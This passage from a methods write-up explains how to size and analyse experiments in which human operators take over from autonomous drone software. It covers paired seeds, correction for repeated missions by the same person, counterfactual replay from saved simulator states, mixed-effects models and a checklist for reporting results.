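Here 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With paired seeds, the number depends on how often the two arms end differently, which was 24 times in 200, or 12%:

paired seeds = [1.96 × √0.12 + 0.84 × √(0.12 − 0.06²)]² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 259

Pairing therefore cuts the number of hybrid missions needed from 611 to 259. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because software can fly thousands of unpaired missions with little effort. If researchers used those missions to estimate the software's success rate almost exactly, the hybrid arm would need about 320 missions without pairing. The stronger reason to pair is that it separates the software failures that takeover recovers from the successes that takeover loses.

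All of these numbers assume that the missions are independent, but missions by the same person aren't. Agbeyibor and colleagues report that a few people in the ship search continually overrode the automated pilot's search pattern because they preferred to choose their own. If a habit like that loses one mission, it will probably lose others. The number of missions therefore has to grow by this factor:

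inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of hybrid missions per person. Each mission's result is measured as the difference from the software's result on the same seed, and r is the correlation between any two of one person's results. With 30 missions per person and r = 0.05, the inflation is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so even this weak correlation more than doubles the number of missions needed.

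| Hybrid missions per person | Inflation | Hybrid missions needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 259 | 259 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 376 | 38 |
| 30 | 2.45 | 635 | 22 |
| 60 | 3.95 | 1,024 | 18 |

Doubling the missions per person from 30 to 60 reduces the number of people needed by only four. However many missions each person flies, an experiment with these rates needs at least 13 people (259 × 0.05, rounded up), so the 11 people in the airport study and the 10 in the wildfire study would be too few to detect a six-point gain reliably. If r were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the minimum would be 52. Nobody has published r for drone takeover, so a pilot study should estimate it first.

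The same correction weakens the result in the worked example. If about seven people flew the 200 hybrid missions, roughly 30 each, McNemar's statistic would fall from 6.0 to about 2.4, p would rise to about 0.12, and the confidence interval would widen to between −1 and 13 points.

Because the schedule works in groups of four, the study would need 24 people rather than 22. They would fly 720 hybrid missions and 720 human-only missions, taking 24 hours in total at the airport study's pace, or up to about 40 hours if everyone had to fly at normal speed. Recruitment may be harder than the flying, because if people dropped out as often as in the airport study, researchers would have to recruit about 66 people to end up with 24.

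### Replaying a mission without the takeover

Paired seeds show how much the option to take over adds to a whole set of missions. To find out which takeovers helped, researchers can use counterfactual replay, in which the software continues from the moment when the person stepped in:

1. At each takeover, the simulator saves its complete state.
2. After the mission, researchers load that state and let the software carry on without the person.
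3. They repeat this many times, with new random numbers each time, and count the wins.
4. They compare the software's share of wins with what happened after the takeover.

The saved state has to include the aircraft, the intruder's plan and whatever the software has in memory. The airport software chooses each turn using positions from the last three time steps, so saving only the current positions would change its next decision.

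Suppose an operator takes over as an intruder slips past the defenders, and wins the mission. The software wins 30 of 100 replays from the saved state, so the operator gets credit for 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 of a win. In another mission, the software wins 95 of 100 replays but the operator loses, so the operator's score is 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. If the operator had won that mission, the credit would have been only 0.05, because the software would nearly always have won anyway.

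Dividing the sum of these credits by the number of missions, including those without a takeover, gives a second estimate of the gain over autonomy. Only the first takeover in each mission should count, because the final result already reflects everything the operator did afterwards. With 100 replays, each estimate of the software's chances is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points, but the errors largely cancel out over many missions.

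Saving the state again when control returns to the software helps separate the operator's skill from luck. If the software would win 30% of replays from the takeover and 75% from the return, the operator raised the chance of winning by 45 percentage points, even if a missed radar contact later lost the mission. A lower win rate from the return than from the takeover would identify operators who steer out of one danger but leave the drone in a worse position.

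Replay starts from takeovers that happened, so it provides little evidence about those that should have happened. Researchers can also save the state at known failures, such as the moments when the ship-search software could find no safe command, and ask other participants to take over from there. If the new participants usually succeed, the original operators probably lost those missions because they didn't notice the problem. If the new participants usually fail, better warnings will help only if they come earlier.

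One of the method's three main limits is that small differences grow. After a few seconds, a replay may have different radar misses and drone positions, and a different outcome, so a single replay can't establish what would have happened. A hundred replays give a probability, which is all researchers can know if chance affects the mission.

Opponents that react are harder to replay. An intruder that follows fixed waypoints behaves the same way in every replay, but one that watches the defenders may change course because of the takeover. The simulator can replay such an opponent only if software controls it and the saved state includes its memory. A human opponent would remember the first attempt. Researchers could substitute software that imitates the person, but the result would depend on how accurate the imitation is.

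Replay also misses any effect that the option to take over has before anyone uses it. An operator in the ship search who knows they can redirect the aircraft may watch its path closely and classify fewer ships. If they never take over, replay gives the option a value of zero, even though watching the path took attention away from classifying ships. Measuring this effect requires an autonomous arm in which the operator still classifies ships but can't control the aircraft. The same design is right for any study in which the operator has another job to do.

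### Allowing for differences between people

The inflation factor is a rough correction for planning an experiment. For the final analysis, a mixed-effects model can estimate the average gain while allowing people and missions to differ. For missions that end in a win or a loss, it could have this form:

log-odds of winning = baseline + mission + hybrid × (average gain + person)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. "Hybrid" is 1 in the hybrid arm and 0 in the autonomous arm, so the person affects the result only when somebody could take over. "Mission" allows some seeds to be harder than others. The model assumes that people's differences from the average follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width, rather than treating each person as a separate case. To include the human-only arm, researchers would add another term of the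 same kind.

In the worked example, moving from 80% to 86% raises the log-odds from 1.39 to 1.82. Few readers will know what a rise of 0.43 means for an airport, so researchers should convert the result back into percentage points.

Differences between people can be much larger than differences between conditions. In the wildfire simulation, average situation awareness was almost the same with and without the assistant, but Dulchinos and colleagues report that individual scores ranged from 15 to 41.

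Agbeyibor and colleagues used mixed-effects models for workload, damage and mission time in the ship search. For situation awareness, they used tests that treat the 216 answers from 27 people as independent. This probably did little harm, because each person answered equally often at low and high workload, so most differences between people cancelled out. Those differences wouldn't cancel out in a comparison of hybrid and autonomous arms, because the autonomous arm has no people. Treating repeated measurements from the same person as independent could then make a chance result look significant.

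A mixed-effects model needs enough people to estimate how much they differ, and seven is too few. As a simple check, researchers can calculate each person's gain over the software on the seeds they flew, then test whether the average of those gains is above zero. With 24 people, that test has 24 data points, however many missions each person flew. If its result differs sharply from the model's, researchers should find out why before publishing either one.

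### What to report

A paper on takeover should give:

- the software version and its success rate when flying alone
- the seeds, and how the researchers chose them
- who could start a takeover, and what returned control to the software
- how many people started, finished and dropped out, and how many missions each flew
- the order of the conditions and the practice before each
- wins and losses in all three arms, including missions in which nobody took over
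- recovered failures and lost successes, as counts
- the gain over autonomy and over the better arm, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated missions by the same person
- any measure, exclusion or test that the researchers chose after seeing the data
- the command logs, and the saved states if the paper uses replay
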